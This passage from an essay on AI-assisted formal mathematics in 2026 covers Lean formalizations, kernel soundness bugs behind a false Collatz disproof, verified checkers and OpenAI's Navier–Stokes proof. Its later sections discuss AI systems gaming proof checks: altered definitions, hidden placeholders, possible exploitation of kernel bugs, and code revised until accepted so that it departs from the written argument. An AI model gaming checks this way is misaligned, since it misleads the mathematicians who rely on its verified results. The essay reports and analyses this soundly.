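- 26 sporadic groups that fit no pattern, the largest of which, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

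The hard part of classifying the finite simple groups is proving that the list is complete. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 people. In November 2024, a participant in a Zulip chat thought it would be "hopeless" to get people to formalize something so long. The participant suggested it as a standard challenge for AI, because the arguments need far less advanced machinery than the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

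On 26 October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced that it had formalized the classification of finite simple groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. People were more involved than in the Fermat project. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, list 31 contributors, and they gave the agents a blueprint. Even if all 31 had worked all 24 days, the total would be about three work-years, not counting the time spent building the system. The Feit–Thompson theorem, which Gonthier's team took six years to formalize, is only the first major step of this proof.

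Most of the problems the agents found in the published proof were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and missing assumptions. Axiom counts 34 "noteworthy deviations" from the published record that it had to resolve, or about one for every 440 pages. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem.

That theorem belongs to a strategy that Richard Brauer promoted in 1954, which was to identify a finite simple group from the centralizers of its involutions. An involution is an element that undoes itself when applied twice, and its centralizer is the set of elements that commute with it. Feit and Thompson showed that every finite simple group except the cyclic ones has an even number of elements, so it contains an involution. But a centralizer may contain an odd-sized piece that does not come from such a piece of the whole group, which makes the group harder to identify.

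The alternating group on seven objects is an example. Let t be the involution that swaps 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. The permutations in the group that commute with t form its centralizer. They all keep 5, 6 and 7 among themselves, and they include the two rotations of those three objects. With the identity, these rotations form a subgroup of order 3 that is normal in the centralizer, the kind of subgroup used to break a group into smaller pieces. The whole group is simple and has no normal subgroup of odd order except the identity. A group is called unbalanced when the centralizer of an involution has a normal subgroup of odd order that does not lie in such a subgroup of the whole group. The Unbalanced Group Theorem classifies these groups.

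Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that Axiom found counterexamples to a claim on which the 1986 proof of the theorem depends. The classification of finite simple groups relies on this theorem. Axiom proved the theorem by another route, so results that rely on the classification do not have to change. Axiom's accompanying paper is about that proof rather than the classification as a whole.

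To trust the Fermat proof, a reader has to understand one line of Lean and a few definitions from Mathlib. The classification requires more because its statement has to define every group on the list. By Buzzard's count on the Xena Project blog, the file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. Most of the sporadic groups are not yet in Mathlib, so their definitions come from Tau Ceti. According to its repository, AI systems write and review this library's code, while people control the roadmaps that direct the work. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully, although the forum participant in 2024 had expected defining them to be the easy part.

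Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the formal statement is correct is that Axiom's code proves it. If the definition of the Monster described some other group by mistake, the real Monster would be a finite simple group missing from the list. The theorem would then be false, and Lean should not have accepted a proof. This reasoning works well for detecting a definition that is wrong or too narrow, but not one that is too broad. If one of the families included every finite group, proving the list complete would be trivial.

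Separate definitions of the same groups would help catch such mistakes. Höhn (2026), in *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, has built eight of the infinite families and 15 of the 26 sporadic groups, not including the Monster, and has proved in Lean how large they are and that they are simple. A proof that these groups match the ones in Tau Ceti would be a good reason to trust Tau Ceti's definitions.

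### Should AI formalize all of mathematics?

On 8 September 2026 the mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman launched the Mathematics Autoformalization Project (MAP), which Hales describes as an attempt to translate "all known math into formal code". Lichtman compares it to the Human Genome Project and estimates that it would take about 10 billion lines of Lean. The sources give little support for that estimate. Formalizing Armstrong's paper and the classification took about 1,900 to 2,900 lines per page, and at that rate 10 billion lines would cover roughly 3 to 5 million pages.

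Asher supports MAP because AI systems will soon produce more mathematics than people can read, and a machine can check a new theorem only once the older results it depends on are in Lean. At present every project formalizes that background for itself, and the versions in the Fermat, unit distance and sphere packing proofs are incompatible. If two projects each define modular forms, for example, no one can apply the first project's theorems to the second project's forms until someone proves that the definitions agree. Asher therefore wants one public library, independent of any company, that defines each concept once and links each formal statement to its source.

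Avigad, Buzzard and five other experienced formalizers share the goal but are alarmed by calls to reach it as quickly as possible. They argue that nobody seriously doubted the proofs of sphere packing or Fermat's Last Theorem, so formal versions are worth having only if people can use them to do more mathematics. They write that "a lousy formalization of existing results is worse than no formalization at all." Spending millions on libraries that nobody uses would be a waste, and they fear it could also discourage good research and make it hard to try again later. They think Anthropic's 13 million lines probably have little lasting value, and Buzzard is continuing with his own formalization of a more modern proof.

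In September Buzzard had sounded more hopeful, telling Anthropic that AI formalizations "are now robust enough to be built upon". The two opinions are compatible, because the agents in the Fermat project built thousands of theorems on top of one another, but an outsider who wants to reuse one will often find that it covers only the special case the agents needed. Anthropic itself says that most of the code is machine-written and not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept.

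The warning underrates correctness. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, puts it first among the reasons to formalize, and ten days after the warning appeared, Axiom announced the error in the 1986 proof. The classification was no more in doubt than Fermat's Last Theorem, but a rushed formalization of it still exposed an error that group theorists needed to know about. For finding such errors, it hardly matters whether the code is elegant.

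The concern about upkeep is harder to dismiss. At the speed of the Fermat build, compiling 10 billion lines once would take a 96-core machine nearly six months, and a new version of Lean comes out every month. Asher accepts that Lean still lacks the tools for this, such as builds spread across many machines and automated maintenance. Tau Ceti already automates some of its maintenance. A program checks every hour for a newer version of Mathlib, and AI workers repair whatever the update breaks.

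The proposers have also made concessions on reuse. Even before the warning, Asher conceded that the Fermat code would be difficult to build on. On 4 November Axiom released a formal version of the Stacks Project, a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry, in about 16 million lines. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* presents it as an integrated library whose definitions and theorems researchers can import into new proofs. `StacksCore` contains code that a person has compared with the original text and brought up to Mathlib's standards, while `StacksFrontier` contains AI-written code still waiting for that review. This provides much of what the critics wanted, provided that enough people volunteer to move code from `StacksFrontier` to `StacksCore`.

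The 32 mathematicians at a Harvard summit in October favoured a slower approach. In Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), they recommended that subject experts guide the construction and maintenance of reusable libraries, and that departments give credit for this work when they hire and promote.

In early December, Google DeepMind released AI-written formalizations of 27,939 papers, according to a count quoted in Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI*. They come with a shared library of definitions. Some of the proofs assume "megatheorems", known results that nobody has yet formalized and that the code adds as axioms. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* warns that people still need to verify whether the formal statements are faithful to the papers. If checking the main statement of each paper took an hour, one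 person working full time would need about 14 years. DeepMind also cautions against treating every discrepancy as an error in the original, since the AI may have mistranslated it or missed an unstated convention.

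## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture: errors in the checking software

A formal proof is only as trustworthy as the kernel that accepts it. In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that starts with any positive whole number, halves it if it is even, multiplies it by 3 and adds 1 if it is odd, and then repeats with the result. Starting from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Starting from 27 takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232 before reaching 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and computers have tested a vast range of numbers without finding an exception. Disproving it would require showing that at least one number never reaches 1, because its sequence either enters a different loop or grows without limit.

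On 25 July the computer scientist Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the conjecture, written in Lean with help from AI. It contained no `sorry`, Lean reported that it used no axioms, and the external checker nanoda also accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that should be impossible to prove. De Moura writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that his team had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report. They released a corrected version of Lean the same day.

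Since anything follows from `False`, Kumar's proof had no real connection to the Collatz conjecture, and the same trick would have proved the conjecture just as easily. Jonathan Brossard, a security researcher, used the trick to prove that 0 = 1. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) shows that Lean again listed no axioms, so the command that exposes most bad proofs would not have exposed this one.

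### An unchecked part of a definition

The bug concerned inductive types, which are definitions that list every way to build an object of some kind. For example, a natural number is either 0 or one more than another natural number. A family tree could be defined as a person together with a list of family trees, one for each child. This definition is nested, because the type it defines appears inside another type, the list. To check a nested definition like this one, the kernel first replaces the list type with a copy that can hold only family trees, and then checks the tree and the copy together.

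Some types also take an input that their definition never uses, which de Moura calls a phantom parameter. For instance, a programmer might attach a label to a type of list that doesn't affect what the list contains. When the kernel made its special-purpose copy of such a type, it dropped the unused input. The kernel checked the copy but not the input, so someone could supply a nonsensical expression, such as one that treats an object of one type as an object of another. Because Lean treats statements as types, confusing one type with another can lead to a proof of something false.

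Nobody would have run into this by accident, because when a user writes a definition in the normal way, the elaborator checks these inputs and reports the error. Kumar's proof used metaprogramming (Lean code that generates other Lean code) to send the definition straight to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting metaprogramming, but de Moura rejected the idea as misguided. Lean is designed on the assumption that everything outside the kernel may be faulty or hostile, and an attacker could get around the elaborator anyway by writing Lean's compiled files directly. The fix was to make the kernel check these inputs itself. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0-rc2* (2026), a further change in August made the kernel reject another kind of irregular definition that could go undetected in the same unchecked places.

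Comparator relies on a kernel to judge the proof, so it was no protection, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges.

### Why nanoda accepted the proof too

Chris Bailey wrote nanoda separately from Lean's own kernel, which is in C++. Nanoda didn't have the Lean bug, and it checked the input that the official kernel skipped. But Kumar had tested his proof with a week-old version of nanoda that had an unrelated bug in how it handled projections. A projection is an expression that takes one part out of a compound object, such as the left half of a proof of "p and q". Each projection includes the type of the object it takes apart, and the old nanoda did not check that this type was correct. Kumar's proof had a faulty projection in the place that the official kernel never checked.

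Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and a fix came out a week before Gopinathan reported the one in Lean. De Moura writes that Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who works at the Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, suggested instead that both bugs came to light at about the same time because models strong enough to find them had only just become available.

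De Moura concludes from the episode that a second kernel is still worth running, because fooling both took two distinct bugs. That is fair, but the Lean bug made the second kernel easier to fool than usual. The official kernel ignored whatever was in the unchecked place, so an attacker could put anything there that would fool another checker.

### Other bugs found in 2026

The Collatz bug was one of many. In March, people using Claude Opus 4.6 found seven soundness bugs in Rocq. On 22 July, three days before Kumar published his repository, a new version of Lean fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes this bug as less serious. An attacker could use it only by running hostile code in the same process as the kernel, and such code can already do damage in more direct ways. The bug did not affect Comparator.

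After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI checked the kernel with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity and found several more mistakes. De Moura reports that nanoda caught all of them. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), the notes for the version released on 10 August, lists the July and August repairs. Five of them fixed soundness bugs, including Hulin's and the one behind the Collatz proof, and a sixth fixed a possible soundness bug. Two of the five bugs could let a false proof pass comparator unless the user also ran an external checker. On 24 August, de Moura published a second postmortem, which covered the bug hunt.

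All of these Lean bugs were programming mistakes in the kernel. A mistake in the logic itself would be much worse, because every correctly written checker would share it. Early set theory had such a mistake, because it allowed the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. In 1901 Bertrand Russell asked whether this set is a member of itself, and either answer implies the other. Hales explains that type theory, which Russell helped to invent, makes a definition of this kind a syntax error. Nobody found a flaw in Lean's logic in 2026, although some people worried that nested types might be a weak point. Breitner thought this worry was exaggerated, because the theory reduces nested types to simpler ones in a plausible way, although the code that does this is messy.

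Errors can also lie in the compiler and the runtime, the software that turns Lean programs into machine code and supports them as they run. In September the security company Trail of Bits published a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem a few lines long, with Lean's double ticks beside it. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, explains that it used a bug in the function that extracts part of a text. Under Lean's logical definition, a piece taken from an extremely distant position is empty, but the compiled function returned the whole text. The proof used the logical definition to show that the piece was empty and the compiled function to show that it wasn't, then derived Fermat's theorem from the contradiction. Ilunga's team came across the bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

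Anyone who looked at the axiom list would have noticed this error, because the list includes a `_native` axiom when a proof relies on compiled code, as this one did. The Lean team merged a fix for the most dangerous part within about three hours and fixed the remaining mismatch five days after the report.

The tools around the kernel can also mislead, sometimes harmlessly. For example, the test site described below records any crash of nanoda as a rejection of the proof. In December 2025 Nehal Patel posted examples of a more common problem on the Lean community's Zulip chat: AI-written solutions that compiled with no `sorry` but failed SafeVerify. A user who relied on compilation alone would have accepted them.

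### Is Lean's kernel too big?

Lawrence Paulson, the Cambridge computer scientist who created Isabelle, argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that the design is at fault because Lean and Rocq put too much into their kernels. Inductive types are part of Lean's basic logic, so its kernel needs a good deal of code to handle them. Isabelle and HOL Light start from a few simple principles and construct such types outside the kernel, as ordinary mathematics. This takes far more work, but a mistake there cannot lead to a contradiction. Paulson quotes Russell, who wrote in 1919 that postulating what one wants has "the advantages of theft over honest toil".

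Paulson also doubts the value of external checkers. They need a complete record of every proof, which takes up a lot of memory. He compares this to towing a spare car in case of a breakdown, and writes that he knows of no case where a separate checker caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. With the Collatz proof, the external checker failed as well as the kernel.

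The complaint about external checkers was out of date two days later, when de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the bugs from Selsam's search. But those bugs were found by deliberately looking for them, and Paulson could still reply that no external checker is known to have stopped a false proof that someone was presenting as real.

Lean's developers are moving closer to Paulson's position on the size of the kernel. Arthur Adjedj is simplifying the logic that a kernel has to implement and working on smaller kernels. In August Breitner announced a tool that constructs all of Lean's inductive types from five basic ones and proves that the usual rules hold for them. This is close to what Paulson means by honest toil, though Breitner's purpose was to make it easier to prove a checker correct.

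### What a second checker adds

Suppose a checker wrongly accepts one invalid proof in 1,000. The benefit of adding a second, equally good checker depends on where the invalid proofs come from and what the two programs have in common.

| Source of the invalid proofs | To fool one checker | To fool both |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistakes, checkers unrelated | 1 proof in 1,000 | 1 proof in 1,000,000 |
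| Honest mistakes, half the errors shared | 1 proof in 1,000 | 1 proof in 2,000 |
| Deliberate search for bugs | 100 hours of searching | about 200 hours |

If the checkers have unrelated errors, adding the second makes an accidental failure a thousand times rarer. If the second also accepts half of the invalid proofs that the first accepts, adding it only halves the rate. The rate hardly matters against someone who is looking for bugs, because an attacker does not submit proofs at random. If an AI system takes 100 hours to find a usable bug in one checker, it takes about 200 to find one in each of two, plus some time to combine them in a single proof. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how nanoda can be an excellent safeguard against accidents and still accept Kumar's proof.

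Lean's checkers do share errors. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean was the first complete checker for Lean 4 (the current version) other than the official kernel. As Carneiro (2024) explains in *Lean4Lean*, he wrote it in Lean so that he could prove things about it, and it took 20 to 50% longer to run than the official kernel. But he based it closely on the kernel's C++ code, and it also had the Collatz bug. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that it is "not really an independent implementation".

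The Arena is a public test site that Breitner announced in January in *Lean Kernel Arena* (2026). It runs every submitted checker on the same collection of valid and invalid proofs. By late November it had 36 checkers, including one each in COBOL, Fortran and the typesetting language TeX. The number of independent checkers is smaller, because the Arena has listed the official kernel in two versions, several programs in two or three programming languages each, and variants of nanoda such as sonanoda.

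The checkers' errors on Lean Kernel Arena are clustered. Of the 36 checkers, 27 accepted none of the 97 invalid proofs, although some skipped a few or ran out of time. The other nine made 29 wrong acceptances. If these had been spread at random, more than two or three checkers would hardly ever have accepted the same invalid proof, but six accepted one of them. The overlap is partly because some of the six are closely related programs. The rest is probably because programmers working separately tend to make mistakes in the same difficult areas, since at least 16 of the 29 wrong acceptances were in tests about nested types.

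The collection now includes a test that appears to be modelled on the Collatz bug. Thirty-one checkers rejected it in November, four gave no verdict, and one experimental checker still accepted it. Lean4lean now rejects all 97 invalid proofs. However, developers can download most of the tests and fix whatever fails, so a perfect score shows only that a checker has none of the known bugs.

### Checkers with a proof of their own

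Since October 2026 Lean has included a command, `lake check`, that takes several of these precautions at once. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the command exports the finished proof to a file and has a separate copy of the official kernel recheck it inside a sandbox. The code that produced the proof is no longer running by then, which rules out attacks that need hostile code in the same process as the kernel, as Hulin's bug did. With the option `--paranoid`, the command also runs nanoda, lean4lean, two newer kernels called con-leche and con-ron, and a version of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted. The ordinary version might give a wrong answer in that case.

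Con-leche is meant to end the race between people who find bugs and people who fix them. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says it was always clear to him that the real solution was a checker for Lean with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. Carneiro had worked for years on such a proof for lean4lean, but it did not yet cover inductive types, where the bug was. De Moura believes Carneiro would have found the bug when he reached them, because the proof would have failed.

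On 30 July, while on leave, Breitner asked Claude to modify nanoda so that it would justify each step it took within a simple version of set theory. Every proof it accepted would then have come with its own guarantee, although this would have proved nothing about the checker in general. After a few weeks the program could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow for practical use, and Breitner abandoned it. The tool for constructing inductive types from five basic ones was a by-product of this work.

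Claude wrote both the next checker, con-leche, and its proof, under what de Moura describes as heavy supervision by Breitner. The proof interprets each Lean type as a set and the objects of that type as the set's members. It shows that this interpretation works for every collection of definitions and proofs that con-leche accepts. `False` corresponds to the empty set, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of `False`, because that proof would have to be a member of the empty set. The theorem covers undiscovered programming mistakes as well as known ones. Con-leche is also fast, and de Moura reports that it checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds using eight threads.

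The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The set theory in which the proof interprets Lean must itself be consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system as strong as Lean's cannot establish its own consistency.
- Lean's official kernel must have been right to accept the proof about con-leche. This is circular, but not badly so. A bug would do harm only if Claude's proof happened to exploit it, and nanoda accepts con-leche's code too.
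- The formal statement must capture what people mean by a checker that never accepts anything false. An AI system wrote this proof, so people have to read its statement with the same care as any other.
- The compiled program must behave as the Lean code prescribes, which depends on Lean's compiler and runtime. The string bug that Trail of Bits found was an error of this kind, though it didn't affect the kernel.

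Con-ron, a Rust translation of con-leche, deals with the last assumption. Breitner used AI to write the translation, then used Aeneas, a tool for proving things about Rust programs in Lean, to show that it follows con-leche's checking procedure. Rust has a different compiler and runtime, and de Moura considers it very unlikely that both would have the same bug. Running both programs therefore protects well against compiler errors, but hardly at all against an error in the theorem about con-leche, because con-ron follows the same procedure.

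Other checkers have been verified down to the machine code. Paulson recommends one of these, the CakeML project's Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, to anyone whose main concern is soundness. According to CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking*, users still have to trust the project's formal description of the processor and its memory, as well as the proof assistant the team used for the verification.

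Con-leche is cautious: on the Arena, it accepted no invalid proofs, but it gave no verdict on three of the 97 invalid proofs and six of the 150 valid ones, including a large project that many of the other checkers accept. People still used it in November, when con-leche and nanoda both accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

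A misleading statement remains misleading however many kernels accept its proof. Karazoupis (2026) tested this in December in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, using Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives 0. Karazoupis replaced the requirement that two primes add up to the target with the requirement that their sum minus the target equals 0. The primes 3 and 3 then work for every even number from 6 upwards, including 20, because 6 − 20 counts as 0. All six kernels on a public comparator site correctly accepted the proof, because the altered statement is true, but it is not Goldbach's conjecture.

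### Would an AI system cheat this way unasked?

Brossard quotes de Moura's first reaction to Gopinathan's report: "This is going to keep happening." De Moura added that AIs are "really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels." On the Xena Project blog, Buzzard writes that some people now cite the bug and reward hacking as reasons to think a check in Lean means very little. He disagrees equally with them and with those who think such a check settles everything.

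Breitner's account is more reassuring. He wrote on 3 December that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. He dismissed the apparent exceptions as "publicity stunts" in which a person had made an agent look sneaky.

De Moura is right about what AI systems can do, since they helped to find most of the bugs described here within about six months. Breitner, however, is talking about what they do when their task is only to prove a theorem. He is well placed to hear of any such case, but he can only report those that came to light. Unlike a false disproof of a famous conjecture, a false lemma deep inside several million lines of AI-written code might not attract attention at once, particularly if everybody already believes the main theorem.

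AI systems already take easier shortcuts without being asked, such as the altered definitions and hidden placeholders described earlier. An agent that can get credit for a `sorry` has no need to attack the kernel. Jason Rute, who works on AI and theorem proving, wrote in the Zulip Chat Archive in December 2025 that AI systems had rarely exploited Lean's quirks so far but might do so more often. Comparator blocks the easier shortcuts, so an agent has to find either a real proof or a bug in the kernel. If the problem is beyond its ability, the bug may be easier to find. Breitner's observation is good evidence about the agents of 2026, but relying on it for agents under stronger pressure to succeed would be unwise.

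Formal proofs have one advantage over proofs that a referee or a language model has approved. An exported proof is a fixed file, and people can check it again whenever someone repairs a kernel or writes a better one. If the proof depended on a bug, the repaired kernel will reject it. For this reason, Brossard advised everyone who uses Lean for security work to recheck their proofs. Twenty-five of the Arena's 36 checkers, including con-leche and the repaired official kernel, accepted the whole of Mathlib in November, so the library evidently does not rest on any of the summer's bugs.

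De Moura says that the present method of rechecking, which exports a whole project and checks it from the beginning, does not scale to the largest AI-written projects. One recent project has more than 50 million lines of Lean, and some proposed libraries would have over a billion. His team is working on a more compact export format and on checkers that process only what has changed.

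## The Navier–Stokes equations: when the written proof and the checked proof differ

Even a perfect kernel checks only the code it receives. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations both as a paper of more than 120 pages and as a Lean project. Critics soon found places where the argument in the paper differs from the one in Lean.

The equations describe how a fluid such as water flows. For a fluid of constant density the main one is

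∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p = ν∆u + f,

where u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f any outside force, such as gravity. It is Newton's second law. The first two terms are the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid, and the others are the forces on it from pressure, friction and outside. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that solutions exist in a generalized sense, but nobody knew whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth. The alternative is blow-up, in which the speed becomes infinite at some point within a finite time. Real fluids can't do that, so the equations would have stopped describing them.

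In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the Navier–Stokes problem one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Charles Fefferman's official description lists four statements, and proving any one of them solves the problem.

| | Fluid filling all of space | Flow that repeats in every direction |
|---|---|---|
| Always smooth, with no outside force | A | B |
| Blow-up for some smooth start and smooth force | C | D |

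### A vortex that spins itself to infinite speed

OpenAI proved statements C and D of the Millennium Prize problem. In OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a smooth force sets a fluid at rest in motion, and a vortex forms that narrows and speeds up without limit while the total energy stays finite.

The mathematicians Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren give a more readable account of the argument in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026). In their account, the blow-up happens at time t = 1 and the speed grows slightly faster than 1/√(1 − t). When the core of the vortex is ten times narrower and about ten times shorter, the fluid in it moves about ten times faster. The energy per unit of volume is then about 100 times greater, but the volume is about 1,000 times smaller, so the core holds only about a tenth of the energy. OpenAI compares the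 core to spaghetti, since it gets longer relative to its width. By Lei and Ren's formulas, the width has to shrink by a factor of more than 10²⁰⁰ before the ratio of length to width grows tenfold.

Such a vortex does not satisfy the equations by itself. The terms don't balance, and an outside force that made up the difference would also become infinite. OpenAI's construction supplies the missing force from within the fluid by adding small, rapid oscillations called pulses. A wave like cos s averages to zero, but its square averages to one half, so two components of velocity that oscillate in step carry momentum across the flow. The shear in the vortex first amplifies each pulse, and then viscosity damps it.

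A pulse of strength a carries momentum proportional to a², which is never negative, so the pulses can push only in a limited range of directions. The vortex must therefore be shaped so that the missing push lies in that range. Further rounds of corrections reduce the remaining error until the outside force and all its derivatives fade to zero at the moment and place of the blow-up.

### Did this settle the right problem?

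The result settled the Clay problem as Fefferman wrote it. But Howlett writes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts had been thinking about fluids with no outside force. Howlett quotes the mathematician Luis Silvestre as saying, "The most important problem is unsolved." Diego Córdoba, who has worked for years on the version with an outside force, replied in effect that every real fluid is subject to some force.

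Howlett also reports that three mathematicians had already proved that OpenAI's method can't work without a contrived force. This is evidently the theorem of Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol that Lei and Ren cite in a later paper. By that theorem, a shrinking vortex of this kind stays smooth if the flow satisfies certain bounds and the force is analytic. An analytic force is smooth in such a rigid way that its values near one point determine all the rest. A force of zero is analytic, so the theorem covers the unforced problem too.

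Still, the force needn't be large or rare. Lei and Ren (2026), in *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*, make it as small as they like, provided the fluid starts in motion. Cao, Chi and Nie (2026), in *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, use OpenAI's solution to construct a blow-up close to any given smooth flow, with the same starting velocity. Silvestre's remark from September may already be out of date, because in late November Lei and Ren noted that Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had announced a blow-up with no force, by a different mechanism.

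### Ten thousand agents and a dispute over credit

OpenAI began work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It assigned groups of agents, running on an unreleased model, to all the open problems. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove A or B and others C or D. About 100 agents first found a blow-up in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. The company then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and used its coding tool Codex to pass the most useful ideas between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished after 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce the Lean version. The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as Anthropic's agents generated for Fermat's Last Theorem. An OpenAI researcher estimated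 that the computing cost several million dollars.

The rumours were about Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had announced the Jacobian counterexample, and Buckmaster, a professor at New York University. By 22 August they had a Lean-verified proof of blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth force. They had used several companies' models, including OpenAI's. When they learned that OpenAI had heard about their work, they published early, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement.

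Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning which method the pair were using, Scientific American reported. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* adds that he seemed to suggest that OpenAI's staff or agents might have had access to work the pair did using its models. OpenAI denies this, saying that no person or agent there saw the work before its release and that the proofs differ significantly. It concedes that it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. It recognizes the pair's priority on the forced Euler problem and does not intend to claim the prize. The Lean code can't settle this dispute, or the wider question Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises of whether researchers can safely use AI companies'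 tools on unpublished work.

Both teams owed much to earlier work by Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whom Fefferman called the heroes of the story. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had produced blow-ups by stacking infinitely many layers of flow, but the combined force was not smooth. Lei and Ren distinguish this method from OpenAI's, in which the pulses support a vortex that is already collapsing.

### Where the paper and the code part ways

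On 6 October the mathematicians Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) published a critique, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. It begins with a much smaller case, the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a false proof of this claim and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original expression equals 1. ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), in its Lean version, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true and has a formal proof, but the written proof is still wrong.

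The written and checked proofs can easily differ when an AI system keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it, since Lean doesn't compare the code with the paper. If the written argument is faulty, Lean would reject a faithful translation, so the system has to depart from the argument to get its code accepted. DeDeo and Duede distinguish two requirements for a formal proof to match a written one. The formal statement must represent the theorem adequately, and the formal proof must follow the written proof's steps. ChatGPT's proof about the cubic meets only the first requirement.

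Bastounis and colleagues describe two places where OpenAI's Lean proof fails to track the paper.

One step of the proof undoes a differentiation, for functions that repeat in two directions, and bounds how rough the resulting function can be. To control m derivatives of that function, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the original. The closest Lean theorem requires m + 5, so it is weaker than the paper's version.

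The paper's version is not hard to check. The function is a sum of waves, each labelled by a pair of whole numbers k, and the four extra derivatives supply a factor of about 1/|k|⁴. Undoing the differentiation multiplies this by at most about |k|, which leaves 1/|k|³. Roughly n of the pairs lie at a distance of about n from the origin, so together they contribute about n/n³ = 1/n², and the sum over all n is finite. The Lean proof uses a cruder method that needs one more factor. That factor is available because the functions here are smooth, meaning they have derivatives of every order.

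The second mismatch is more substantial and concerns a bound on the effect of the pressure. A blow-up does not by itself prove alternative C, because the same starting conditions and force might also permit another solution that stays smooth. The paper excludes this by taking two solutions and showing that the difference between their velocities is zero. One step bounds the effect of the pressure within a large region. The paper's bound depends on the size of the velocity difference, while the Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies. The Lean proof also splits the expression differently, so it needs only an elementary property of a certain operator, whereas the paper cites a stronger theorem from the literature.

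When told where to look, ChatGPT described each mismatch in just over three minutes. Bastounis and colleagues also traced both mismatches through the code by hand. They accept that the Lean theorem is correct and do not say that the paper is wrong. They conclude that the paper needs the same peer review as any other.

That is right, though OpenAI had not clearly promised more. Its repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, offers formalizations of the paper's "results", and the main theorems there are alternatives C and D. A mismatch between the written proof and the checked proof does not invalidate those theorems, but the code is then no evidence for the step in the paper where the two differ. That step might still be correct, as the estimate with four derivatives is, or it might be wrong.

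OpenAI does not appear to have answered the critique in public. The most useful response has come from Lei and Ren, though they did not intend it as one. In their two-part account, they worked through the written argument, changed some steps and claimed no original contribution. Their simplified proof of 27 November replaced large parts of the construction, including the long series of corrections. Their work is good evidence that the main ideas in OpenAI's paper work as written, though it does not confirm every line. It also gives other mathematicians a second argument to check.

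### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues go further and call faithful translation by AI "harder than any computational problem". Their argument rests on a sentence from an imaginary textbook. The sentence defines N as the smallest n for which a given equation, containing n and some unknowns, has no solution in natural numbers, then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

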